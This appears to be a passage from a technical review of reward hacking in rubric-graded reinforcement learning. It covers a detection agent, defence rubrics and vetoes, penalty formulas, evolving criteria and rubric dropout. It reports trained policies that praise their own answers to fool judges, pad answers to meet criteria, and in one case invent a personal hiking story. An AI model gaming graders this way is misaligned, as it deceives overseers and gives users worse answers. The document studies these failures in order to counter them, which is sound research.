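Outside an experiment, a developer has no separate clean reward to compare with. Because the onset of hacking is known in CHERRL, Wang and colleagues could test whether a model can find the hacking from ordinary logs. They built an agent that sees the prompts, the rubrics, the rollouts at each step and the total score, but not the two parts of the reward. It can read any step, run statistics and Python code, and keep a list of hypotheses.

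In successful runs, the agent compares early and late rollouts, identifies a candidate such as the "feel free" ending, measures how common it is at various steps, and then narrows the search to the steps where its frequency rises sharply. With Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model, its estimated onsets were off by a total of 120 steps across the six hacked runs. The format run accounted for 82 of those steps, but the change there was so gradual that the estimate still fell within the reference range. General coding agents given the same logs were off by 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps without comparing them missed three of the six runs entirely. The agent cost about five cents per run.

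In an earlier trial with a different model, the agent read little besides the first and last checkpoints. It recognised the hacking in the last one and reported that the hacking began there, at step 631, when it had begun at step 116. People who audit training runs by reading recent high-scoring answers could make the same mistake.

The test is still easier than the real task. The researchers scored the agent on the six hacked runs but not on the two clean ones, so they did not measure how often it raises false alarms. Each run had a single bias with a visible surface feature, and one of the agent's tools looks for known signs of reward hacking. The agent was also less reliable at identifying a bias than at finding when the hacking began. For the HealthBench run that rewarded a warm tone, it came within 7 steps of the correct onset but reported that the policy was padding its answers with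 comments about the answers themselves. The test includes nothing like the most common errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. For example, an answer that meets half of a compound criterion contains no repeated phrase for an agent to count.

### Natural errors and planted ones

Only the Scale AI design can establish which mistakes real judges make, because its judges are unmodified models applying ordinary rubrics. That design also made it possible to test for an incomplete rubric. In CHERRL, the clean reward comes from a judge that applies the same rubric, so a policy that pads its answers to meet more criteria appears to improve. Two of the researchers compared the clean judge's scores with their own at 24 sampled steps and found an average difference of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they graded with the same rubrics, so their check would also miss padding. The results of the run without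 any bonus may be a sign of this problem, since the HealthBench score rose by 4.6 points while the WritingBench score fell from 4.5 to 4.1.

CHERRL's advantage is that the cause is known. When the proxy and the panel diverge in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the gap combines all the judge's weaknesses with the panel's own errors, and there is no way to tell when the policy discovered a particular weakness. With a planted bias, researchers can identify the exact step at which the policy discovers it and compare the run with the same training without the bonus. But the planted bias is less realistic. A bonus of 0.5 for a single phrase is worth half of a perfect rubric score, and most judges' real preferences are probably smaller and less consistent. The runs with α at 0.3 suggest that a weaker bias takes longer to exploit, and the exploitation might not show up at all in a run of ordinary length.

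Both designs still use a model to produce the better score, and a policy can learn to exploit that model too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of noisy graders, describes experiments in which a policy trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict ended up exploiting the gold judge instead, which rated the policy's creative writing very highly.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this with tasks where an exact procedure computes the true reward. Before any training, it measures how often a grader prefers the worse of two texts. A grader that checks only whether an explanation contains the right decision prefers the worse text 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. One that checks whether the explanation cites enough evidence does so 20.8% of the time, because it can't detect padding and favours texts that cite everything. When a policy trained against the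 second grader, its reward from that grader became nearly perfect while its true reward fell behind. A rubric made up almost entirely of presence items has the same weakness. But the true reward can be computed exactly only on tasks simple enough for a program to check.

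## AdvancedIF and penalty items as a defence

In the Tsinghua experiment, the policy learned to praise itself because the researchers had planted a bonus for it. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behaviour at Meta without a planted bonus. A model being trained to follow complicated instructions began to include claims such as "all instructions are followed" in its answers, which misled the judge. The Meta researchers then added criteria that such answers fail.

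### Expert rubrics and a judge trained on human verdicts

AdvancedIF is a benchmark of 1,645 conversations. In 402 of them, a single message contains at least six instructions. Another 736 test whether the model carries over instructions from earlier turns, and 507 depend on a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. Annotators from the data company Surge wrote every prompt and up to 20 yes/no criteria for each, and kept only prompts on which a model had failed. The judge, o3-mini, passes an answer only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5 had the best score in the paper, 77.9%.

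The training method, Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL), uses prompts from people and rubrics written by a model. To train the rubric writer, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's open models, on thousands of expert rubrics. On held-out prompts, this raised the overlap between its criteria and the experts' from an F1 of 0.639 to 0.790.

They also trained Maverick as the judge, in two stages. It first learned to reproduce experts' verdicts and written reasons on about 5,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts then rewarded it for the share of its verdicts that matched the experts'. Its F1 against held-out human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and 0.728 after the second, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723.

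The policy, again Maverick, gets a reward of 1 if the judge finds every criterion met and 0 otherwise. Training raised its AdvancedIF score from 51.4 to 58.1 and its score on MultiChallenge, another multi-turn benchmark, from 37.4 to 40.3. IFEval stayed at about 90.

A reward equal to the share of criteria met gave only 53.6 on AdvancedIF. He and colleagues also report 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two rewards, but the mixture's three category scores average 52.8, so 55.7 is probably a mistake. The benchmark gives no partial credit, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. Even so, the result is some evidence against the idea that hard conditions need a very accurate judge, because this judge was only moderately accurate.

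### Two criteria against self-praise

He et al. added the same two criteria to every training rubric. The answer must be clean, without odd artifacts such as long self-evaluation, and complete, with no cut-off last sentence. Neither is technically a penalty item, because a good answer meets both and neither has a negative weight. But under an all-or-nothing reward, an answer that fails either one gets zero even if it meets all the others.

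The paper compares training with and without these criteria only through example answers, and reports no hacking rates or scores. In the published pair, a user asks for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the two criteria wrote five jokes and stopped. The policy trained without them added a note after most jokes explaining which requirements it met, revised one joke, and then repeated the whole set. He and colleagues say the criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but one pair of answers can't show that.

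A second pair of responses compares judges on a request for a dragon-themed party invitation with only five exclamation marks. With the original Maverick as the judge, the policy wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation marks and rewrote the text again and again. With the fine-tuned judge, it wrote a single clean invitation with no talk about following the rule, but used ten exclamation marks.

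### Rubicon's vetoes

Ant Group had taken a similar approach three months earlier in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025). Its system, Rubicon (distinct from *Rubricon*, the 2026 rubric generator), uses more than 10,000 rubrics from people, models or both. The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples, starting with instruction following and moving on to creative and empathetic writing.

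In the early stages, the reward sometimes rose sharply without the answers getting better. The researchers collected rollouts with unusually high rewards, identified recurring tricks and wrote a "defence rubric" against them for all later stages. The published version covers two patterns: praise for the user's question at the start of the answer, and praise for the answer itself. "This is a great question" counts as the first, while "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't, because it praises the subject rather than the question. A rollout that shows either pattern gets a score of zero, whatever its other merits.

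This is a veto. *CARE* (2026), a later method, writes it as a product:

$$r_{\text{veto}} = r \times s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots$$

where *r* is the ordinary rubric reward and each *s* is 1 if the rollout respects an anti-hacking criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike the all-or-nothing reward in AdvancedIF, this keeps partial credit for rollouts that pass. Like the gates on essential criteria, it makes false alarms expensive. If a student asks whether a research question is a good one, an honest reply that opens with "Yes, it's a good question" could get zero.

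Huang and colleagues report that the defence rubric let them train for longer and kept the policy from collapsing, but they give no figures for a run without it. The whole method raised the model's average over seven benchmarks from 65.3 to 70.5, but the model's IFEval score fell from 83.6 to 81.7. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested the released model and also found losses on IFEval and IFBench and gains on open-ended benchmarks. The creative training is a more likely cause of the losses than the veto, since a run on creative tasks alone lost 5.9 points on IFEval.

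### Two ways to count a penalty

A developer who prefers graded penalties to a veto can choose between two common formulas. The first is the clipped sum used so far for the ibuprofen rubric, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives it as the standard form. It subtracts the penalties from the points earned and divides by the sum of the positive weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses the second, which awards points for each fault the answer avoids and divides by the sum of all the weights, counting penalty weights as positive.

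Let *P* be the sum of the positive weights and *N* the sum of the penalty weights without their minus signs. For one rollout, let *G* be the points it gains on positive criteria and *F* the points it loses to penalties. Before clipping,

$$r_{\text{subtract}} = \frac{G - F}{P}, \qquad r_{\text{avoid}} = \frac{G + (N - F)}{P + N}$$

The numerator of the second formula is the numerator of the first plus *N*, so

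$$r_{\text{avoid}} = \frac{P}{P+N}\; r_{\text{subtract}} + \frac{N}{P+N}$$

For the ibuprofen rubric, *P* is 8 and *N* is 4, so the second reward is two thirds of the first plus one third. Every rollout in a GRPO group answers the same prompt under the same rubric, so *P* and *N* are the same for the whole group. Subtracting the group's mean removes the added one third, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of two thirds, so both rewards give identical advantages.

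The clip breaks this equivalence. The second formula never leaves the range from 0 to 1, but the first goes negative whenever an answer loses more points than it gains. Here is a group of four replies, mostly poor:

| Reply | Points | Subtract and clip | Advantage | Pay for avoided faults | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of bleeding risk | 5 | 0.625 | +1.73 | 0.750 | +1.54 |
| Gives no advice | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.333 | 0 |
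| Safer painkiller, false dose | −1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.250 | −0.31 |
| Only a false dose | −4 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.23 |

With the clip, the update discourages an empty reply as strongly as one that gives only a false dose. The second formula scores the two differently, and so would the first without the clip. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes the same flat region in a different scheme, where the judge takes off points for each fault until the total deduction reaches a cap, after which further faults don't change the score.

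*MetaRubric* (2026) scores each penalty item as an avoided fault, then subtracts the points an answer would get just for avoiding faults and divides by the positive weights. These steps turn the second formula back into the first, and *MetaRubric* then clips the result.

Under the first formula, a penalty as large as *P* also works as a veto. If the penalty for a false dose were 8 points instead of 4, no reply containing one could score above 0.

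The choice of formula still matters where GRPO's normalisation doesn't apply. An empty reply scores 0.333 under the second formula, so average rewards from projects that use different formulas may not be comparable. An algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation would also make smaller updates on prompts with many penalty items.

### Credit only for correct answers

When a task has a reference answer, correctness can act as the veto. *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, Tsinghua University) trained models to answer questions with evidence scattered across about 128,000 tokens of documents. Each question requires a chain of eight steps between Wikipedia articles, and the people, places and events along the chain serve as the rubric. A response's rubric score is the share of these items it mentions, divided by the highest share in the group.

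A policy could raise this score by listing every name in the documents, so a wrong answer gets nothing. A correct one gets

$$r = 0.7 + 0.3 \times \text{rubric score}$$

A correct answer that mentions half as many of the names as the best rollout therefore gets 0.85. In a variant, every rollout received the rubric part, so a wrong answer with all the names got 0.3.

The results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, averaged over five benchmarks of long-document reasoning, were:

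| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 53.3 |
| Correctness only | 53.7 |
| Rubric credit for all answers | 57.1 |
| Rubric credit for correct answers only | 59.0 |

So most of the gain came from the rubric, and restricting it to correct answers added 1.9 points. The difference was largest on two benchmarks, at about 5 points each. There was no difference on one benchmark, and the unrestricted version scored 1.4 points higher on another. Each average comes from one training run and its best checkpoint, so part of the 1.9 points could be chance.

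The training logs are better evidence for the explanation than the scores are. With unrestricted credit, correctness and rubric scores were both lower than in the restricted run, but the combined reward was higher because wrong answers also earned points. A developer who compared the runs only by combined reward would therefore have picked the worse one.

The restriction also limited length. Around step 120, many rollouts hit the 32,000-token limit before giving an answer and got zero, and the policy then went back to shorter responses. However, GRPO learns nothing from a group with no correct answer. The method also needs an answer that a judge can mark right or wrong, which the ibuprofen question doesn't have.

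### Faults are harder to list than virtues

Of the model-written criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards*, 13.1% of the medical ones and 14.5% of the science ones are pitfalls, but removing them didn't change the trained policy's HealthBench score. This fits the objection, though the result only covers pitfalls that a model guesses in advance. RubricHub's rubrics mostly list things to include, and Mahmoud and colleagues blame this imbalance for long and inaccurate answers.

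Huang and colleagues and He and colleagues wrote their penalty items after seeing what the policy did, rather than guessing. Their lists are reliable but very short. In one of Rubicon's showcase examples, a user asks when the model has felt most alive, and the trained model describes a solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The untrained model had pointed out that it has no such experiences. Huang and colleagues present the trek as an example of a more human style, but some developers would call it a fabrication, and the two patterns in the defence rubric wouldn't cover it.

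*Eat Your Precision* suggests a way to penalise faults without listing them. Its reward, FORK, is computed by splitting the answer into units of about one sentence. A judge decides whether each unit is factually correct and whether it is needed to meet a rubric criterion. Precision is the share of units that pass both tests, and the reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and the usual rubric score. With equal weights, a padded answer with a rubric score of 0.8 and precision of 0.2 gets 0.32, while a leaner answer that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.6.

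In tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training with FORK produced answers 2.6 times shorter than training with the ordinary rubric reward, and they covered about as much of the rubric. GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the ordinary policy to the untrained model on 10.6% of RubricHub's medical test prompts, and preferred the FORK policy to the untrained model on 68.0%. On HealthBench the figures were 22.1% and 74.1%. These preference results come from a single judge model.

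FORK is also limited by what the rubric leaves out. In the ibuprofen case, no criterion covers whether the person should keep taking the blood thinner. FORK would lower the score of a reply that tells them to stop, but it would also treat the correct advice to keep taking it as padding.

### Judges that read a criterion backwards

A judge scoring a penalty item can easily confuse whether the fault is present with whether the answer is good. If the judge reverses its verdict on the false dose, a reply that meets both positive criteria scores 0.5 instead of 1 when it has no false dose, and 1 instead of 0.5 when it has one. Both scores are off by the penalty's full weight, and training on them teaches the model to commit the fault.

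Developers evidently expect this confusion. A HealthBench-style judge prompt, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reproduces, tells the judge to report whether a criterion is met, "and not whether the response is good or not". *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, explains the same point over several paragraphs and also tells the judge whether the item is negative. These instructions don't show how often judges make this mistake.

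*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of judges for Korean customer-support dialogues, comes closer to measuring the problem. Judges applied affirmative rules with about the same consistency in Korean and English. When the researchers rewrote the same requirement as a negation, agreement fell far more with Korean rubrics than with English ones. In one case, the judge correctly identified the behaviour in the dialogue but applied the negated rule backwards. Reviewers who read a judge's explanations would therefore miss some of these errors.

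The numbers on a rating scale can cause a related confusion. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering but kept the meaning of each level, which shouldn't change a judge's rating. Agreement with the original ratings didn't improve in any of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini, a common training judge, had the largest drop on three benchmarks.

Rubric writers make the same mistake. *Rubrics as Rewards* publishes two pitfalls, each with a weight of −1. The bicarbonate pitfall noted earlier describes a fault, but the other, from a chemistry question, describes good behaviour, not treating boric acid like an ionic compound. If the judge reads both literally, the negative weight correctly penalises the fault but also penalises the good behaviour, and a positive weight would reward both.

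The simplest remedy is to word every criterion so that a good answer meets it, and to use the second formula. This has no downside for GRPO. "Every dose it states is correct" is a better wording than "does not state a false dose", which is still a negation, but a judge then has to decide whether a reply with no dose meets the criterion.

### Penalties and silence

Penalties may teach a policy to leave out useful information, because a reply can't be penalised for a false claim it doesn't make. Suppose a policy earns 3 points for naming a safer painkiller, and the rubric gives nothing for a correct dose but deducts 4 points for a false one. If the policy gets the dose wrong 10% of the time, adding it lowers the expected total from 3 to 2.6. Even a 1% error rate lowers the total slightly, so the policy learns to omit the dose, which the patient needs. Even a small penalty creates this incentive,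 and a larger one strengthens it.

The remedy is to reward the useful behaviour as well. If a correct dose earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 4, including a dose has an expected value of 4 − 8*q*, where *q* is the error rate. This is positive as long as the policy is right more than half the time, a threshold that may be too permissive in medicine. With a penalty of 12, the policy would have to be right more than three quarters of the time.

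The experimental evidence is thin. AdvancedIF and Rubicon give no refusal rates, and neither paper varies the size of its penalties. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports a related problem with the training questions rather than the penalties, in which careless narrowing of the questions produced rubrics that mostly checked whether the answer refused. FORK's answers became much shorter and GPT-5.4 preferred them, so shorter answers aren't necessarily evasive. A direct test would train the same policy with several penalty sizes and count how often each version leaves out something the user needs.

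## Rubrics that change during training

Huang et al. and He et al. read their policies' answers, wrote criteria targeting the faults they saw, and then kept those criteria fixed. But during training the policy learns to meet criteria it used to fail, learns wordings that satisfy the judge without the required substance, and picks up habits that were too rare at the start for anyone to list. Repairing the rubric before training, as in *RubricHub*'s sharpening stage, can't deal with habits that appear only later. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 change the reward while training runs, and DR Tulu, a system for writing long research reports, also trains on evolving rubrics.

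### New criteria from pairs of answers

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, have a model look for criteria that a rubric lacks. Their example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers include this. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds that the precipitate dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant. Both get full marks, although the researchers consider the first better.

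The team, at Scale AI, starts from rubrics that people wrote for each prompt. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The current policy answers the prompt several times, and so does a control model. The control is either the untrained model or the policy from one step earlier.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, one from each side. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and gives each a positive weight.
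3. Another call merges duplicates, which usually leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the rollouts on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The instructions for o3-mini require every criterion to be based on one of the two answers. They also tell it to look for reward hacking, including sudden switches of language that might confuse the judge. The new criteria last for one step, and the process starts again from the human rubric the next time the prompt comes up.

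Rezaei and colleagues support this with a short proof. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of yes/no criteria and the rubric contains only some of them. Let *g* be the gradient, the direction in which the update moves the policy's parameters. Then

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le C \times (\text{total weight of the missing criteria})$$

where *C* depends on the policy and not on the rubric. Each true criterion that o3-mini adds lowers this upper limit, though the actual error may not fall with it.

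They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts and separately on 1,864 science and mathematics prompts. The first three columns below show win rates for the everyday version, and the last shows the science version's accuracy. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
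|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human rubric, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Human rubric, plus pairs with untrained model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Human rubric, plus pairs with previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Pairs of answers worked better than single answers on every test, so comparing answers seems to help o3-mini find useful criteria. The gain of about 8 points on AlpacaEval falls to between 2.4 and 3.5 points with length control, so much of it probably comes from longer answers.

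Rezaei and colleagues don't report what their method costs. Three passes over the 1,864 science prompts, with eight comparisons per prompt, take about 45,000 calls to o3-mini, plus the merging calls and the control model's answers. The judge grades the whole rubric in one call, so the number of judge calls stays the same.

### Penalties that follow the policy

At the health company Sword Health, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for new faults instead of missing virtues. Their main reward comes from a preference reward model, not a rubric. The penalties, though, are ordinary yes/no criteria that a judge checks, so the same loop could run on top of a rubric score. The reward is

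$$r = r_{\text{model}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of active penalties the rollout triggers})$$

Every five steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the 512 rollouts from the previous step, two from each of 16 groups. It is also given their scores and whether each one scored above its group's average. It looks for a flaw that the above-average rollouts share, because training reinforces those rollouts. It must find the flaw in at least two groups, and another call rejects the proposal if an active penalty already covers it. Each round adds at most one penalty. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled rollouts triggers it.

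A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks each rollout against all the active penalties in one call. This adds about 100,000 judge calls over 200 steps. The search for new penalties takes about 40 rounds and runs in the background, so it doesn't hold up training.

The policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, trained on writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient and on writing short stories. When it trained on the reward model alone, its score on MindEval, a test of simulated counselling conversations rated from 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, even though the reward model's score kept rising. With the evolving penalties, its MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. On a creative writing test scored out of 100, its score fell from 58.9 to 54.8 without the penalties and from 62.1 to 60.5 with them. The penalties reduced the decline on both tests but didn't stop it.

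Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy's private reasoning also changed, although the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning traces that named the story prompts' source, a Reddit forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

A sample of 32 rollouts is unlikely to reveal a habit until it is fairly common. If a flaw occurs independently in 10% of rollouts, there is an 84% chance that at least two of the 32 will show it. If it occurs in 1%, the chance is about 4%. A rare but serious fault, such as bad advice to a suicidal patient, could therefore go unnoticed for the whole run. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only respond to a habit after it appears.

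### Criteria with the same verdict for every rollout

New criteria and penalties add to what the judge looks for. *RuACT* (2026), from Zhejiang University and Huawei, instead starts with existing rubric criteria that no longer affect the training update.

GRPO compares each rollout with its group. Suppose all four replies to the ibuprofen question warn of bleeding risk. Each gets the same 5 points, which raise every reward by 0.625. The group's mean rises by 0.625 as well, so no reply's distance from the mean changes, and neither does the standard deviation. If none of the replies warns of bleeding, each loses the same 5 points and the distances again stay the same. In symbols, let *S* be a rollout's points on the other criteria, *w* the weight of this one, *e* its shared verdict and *P* the sum of the positive weights. Then

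$$r_i - \text{mean}(r) = \frac{S_i + we}{P} - \frac{\text{mean}(S) + we}{P} = \frac{S_i - \text{mean}(S)}{P}$$

The term *we* drops out, so a higher weight wouldn't help. The division by *P* disappears too when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

A criterion can influence an update only when some rollouts in a group meet it and others fail it. During 200 steps of training Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*, with eight rollouts per group, all eight met the criterion in 35.7% of cases and all eight failed it in 25.2%, so only the remaining 39% of verdicts could influence an update. Larger groups would help little, because 64 further attempts by the untrained model met only 21% of the criteria that its first eight had all failed.

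The two kinds of dead criterion need different treatment. When every rollout fails a criterion, the policy can often meet it but doesn't do so unless the prompt asks for it. In a sample of 100 such cases, adding the criterion to the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1.1% to 91.3%. When every rollout passes, the criterion is usually too coarse. A separate judge that scored the answers on a finer scale found differences in 71% of those cases.

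When all rollouts fail the same criteria, *RuACT* adds up to three of those criteria to the prompt of a frozen copy of the policy, which writes one guided answer. If that answer scores higher on the whole rubric than every ordinary rollout, training continues with a second objective. At each token of the best ordinary rollout, this objective pulls the policy's predictions towards those of the copy with the criteria in its prompt. The policy thus learns to act on the criteria without having them in its own prompt. The requirement that the guided answer outscore every ordinary rollout rejected more than half of the guided answers. Removing it lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points, so following a few criteria closely evidently harmed the rest of the answer in many cases.

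When every rollout passes a criterion, *RuACT* has a model propose up to five narrower ones and keeps at most three that some rollouts pass and others fail. The original criterion keeps half its weight, and the new ones share the other half. If a 4-point criterion gains two narrower ones, a rollout that meets all three gets 4 points, one that meets the original and one narrower criterion gets 3, and one that meets only the original gets 2.

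The results for Qwen3-4B, with a model from DeepSeek as the test judge, were:

| Training method | HealthBench | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 35.5 | 52.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 37.6 | 56.5 |
| GRPO, more weight on criteria with mixed verdicts | 38.5 | 57.3 |
| Teaching failed criteria only | 38.6 | 57.6 |
| Splitting passed criteria only | 38.8 | 57.3 |
| Both | 40.1 | 59.1 |

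The lead over plain GRPO was similar with a different judge. A much simpler method, discarding every group whose total rewards are all equal, reached 39.3 on HealthBench. The test used only 500 conversations, with one answer to each, so a difference of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance.

All four benchmarks also grade with rubrics, and the policy's answers grew longer during training. Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer answers can meet more criteria while getting worse overall. On MT-Bench, which gives each reply one overall score, the policy's first-turn score rose from 8.31 to 8.64 with training, but the paper compares this result only with the untrained model, not with plain GRPO.

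The method also needs more computation. If the paper's counts cover runs of the same length, the judge had to grade about 76 proposed criteria for every 100 original ones. The guided answers add further computation.

### When the model that revises the rubric is wrong

All three methods rely on a model to determine what a good answer should contain. If the model is wrong, the policy trains on its mistake. If the model has the same gaps in knowledge as the policy, it will miss the most important faults.

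The carbon dioxide example shows how easily this can happen. Rezaei and colleagues say the rubric overlooks a desirable quality, the statement that the limewater reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But that statement is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A model that made the same mistake could compare the two answers, prefer the one with the false claim and add a criterion that rewards it. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs to the true set.

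New criteria can also change the task. One published rubric grades answers to a user who wants an economical way to make a certain chemical from glyoxal, along with the hazards involved. The human rubric has 51 positive points. With the untrained model as the control, o3-mini added 13 criteria worth another 43 points, so nearly half of the positive weight came from a model. Some of the additions reward purification steps, reaction monitoring and advice on scaling up, none of which the user requested, while another rewards concision. One repeats a human criterion about using glyoxal as the starting material. The additions last for only one training step, so such errors can't build on each other, but o3-mini may make the same error at every step.

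The penalties at Sword Health show a clearer drift. GLM 5.2 wrote 20 for counselling, and four of them penalize explaining how or why an exercise works, in slightly different words, although a separate call was supposed to reject duplicates. Some of the four had expired before others were added, but a reply that triggers several active penalties is marked down for each. Telling a patient why an exercise might help is also a normal part of counselling.

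GLM 5.2 also played the patient and acted as judge in the MindEval tests, which could have favoured a policy that avoids what GLM 5.2 marks down. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rate the same conversations. Averaged over the last quarter of training, the lead over the run without penalties was 0.45 points with GLM 5.2, 0.46 with Kimi-K3 and 0.64 with DeepSeek. GLM 5.2's own preferences are therefore unlikely to explain the lead, but the three models may share preferences that psychologists don't. The largest gain, 1.14 points, was on the part of the test that marks down repetitive and formulaic replies, while clinical accuracy rose by only 0.19.

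They also tried to repair the reward model itself, which would have made the penalties unnecessary if it had worked. They retrained it on the original 30,000 or so pairs of answers plus about 15,000 pairs that showed the discovered faults. The policy still raised its score from the retrained model while its MindEval score fell, mostly through different habits. The retrained model was right on 78.6% of test pairs, compared with 78.5% before, so its test accuracy did not indicate how the policy would exploit it.

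*RuACT* provides the most direct evidence on whether revised criteria measure quality. It had a separate judge rate the answers in 300 groups of new rollouts without seeing the rubric verdicts, then measured how often the reward put two answers in the same order as the judge did. Random guessing would match the judge's order 50% of the time.

| Criteria used for the reward | Same order as the judge | Pairs with different rewards |
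|---|---|---|
| Original only | 57.7% | 65.9% |
| With narrower criteria | 60.8% | 88.9% |
| With mismatched narrower criteria | 53.6% | 90.4% |

Shuffled criteria separated the rollouts even more often than correctly matched ones did, but they made the ranking worse. A filter that keeps any criterion with mixed verdicts would therefore let irrelevant ones through. The correctly matched criteria improved the ranking only a little, leaving it not far above chance. The models that proposed and judged these criteria belong to the same Qwen family as the policy, so they may share its blind spots. None of the three papers reports that experts checked the new criteria.

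### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues' Rubric Dropout avoids the problem of a faulty reviser by leaving the text of the rubric unchanged. At each training step, it removes a random share of the criteria from the reward, typically 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three. A phrase that satisfies one generic criterion then earns points only at some steps.

All 16 rollouts in a group must be scored on the same reduced rubric. If the judge scored one ibuprofen reply only on bleeding risk and another only on the false dose, their rewards wouldn't be comparable. The judge already scores all the criteria in one call, so the method adds no judge calls.

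It addresses the divergence between the proxy and gold scores in the medical run with Qwen3-8B. Claude's gold score on HealthBench's hard subset peaked at 31.2% near step 240, while GPT-4o-mini's proxy score rose to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. Claude costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, too much to grade every rollout. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected 41.5% of the criteria, while the reverse was true for only 2.5%, so nearly all their disagreements raised the reward.

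The table gives the gold score averaged over steps 400 to 600, with and without dropout. The science policies answered questions from ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics.

| Policy size | Medicine: none | 30% | 50% | Science: none | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

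Dropout mainly slows the decline and leaves most of the hacking in place. The average gap between proxy and gold fell only from 40.3 to 38.4 points. In the 8B medical runs, the best gold score was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria removed, so a developer who knew to stop near step 240 would have gained almost nothing from it. Removing 60% of the criteria did worse than removing none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

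Yang and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Suppose two replies are each 5 points ahead of their group, one because of a single criterion worth 5 and the other because of five criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has an even chance of removal, both leads average 2.5 points. But the first lead is either 5 or 0, so its standard deviation is 2.5, compared with about 1.1 for the second. A lead that depends on one criterion becomes a noisy signal, which should slow the policy in learning a trick that satisfies only that criterion.

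They also compared dropout with giving more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ. The weighting scheme ended 1.2 points below the plain medical run, whereas a similar scheme beat plain GRPO in *RuACT*. The length of training may explain the difference. At its best checkpoint, the weighting scheme did about as well as the plain medical run, and *RuACT* stopped at step 200, before the gold score began to fall in the 8B medical run. We therefore can't tell from the *RuACT* results whether splitting criteria prevents a later decline.

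### Near-duplicate criteria

Randomly removing criteria works badly when several of them ask for nearly the same thing. One medical rubric asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria concern the age after which the injury becomes rare, and one of these requires a separate section called "Upper Age Limit". A policy that learns to add this section will probably meet all three.

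If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, the chance that all three disappear together is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 12.5\%$$

At least one of them still rewards the section in the other 87.5% of steps. (If the method removes exactly eight of the 16, the chance that all three disappear falls to 10%.) Block Dropout keeps or removes the three together, so none of them rewards the section in 50% of steps.

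The method forms the blocks in one pass before training. A small model turns the text of each criterion into a list of numbers, and the method links criteria whose numbers are similar enough. Because it groups criteria by wording, those in a block aren't always true duplicates. In a rubric about rolling a die, it joined a criterion on listing the six outcomes with one on using correct terms.

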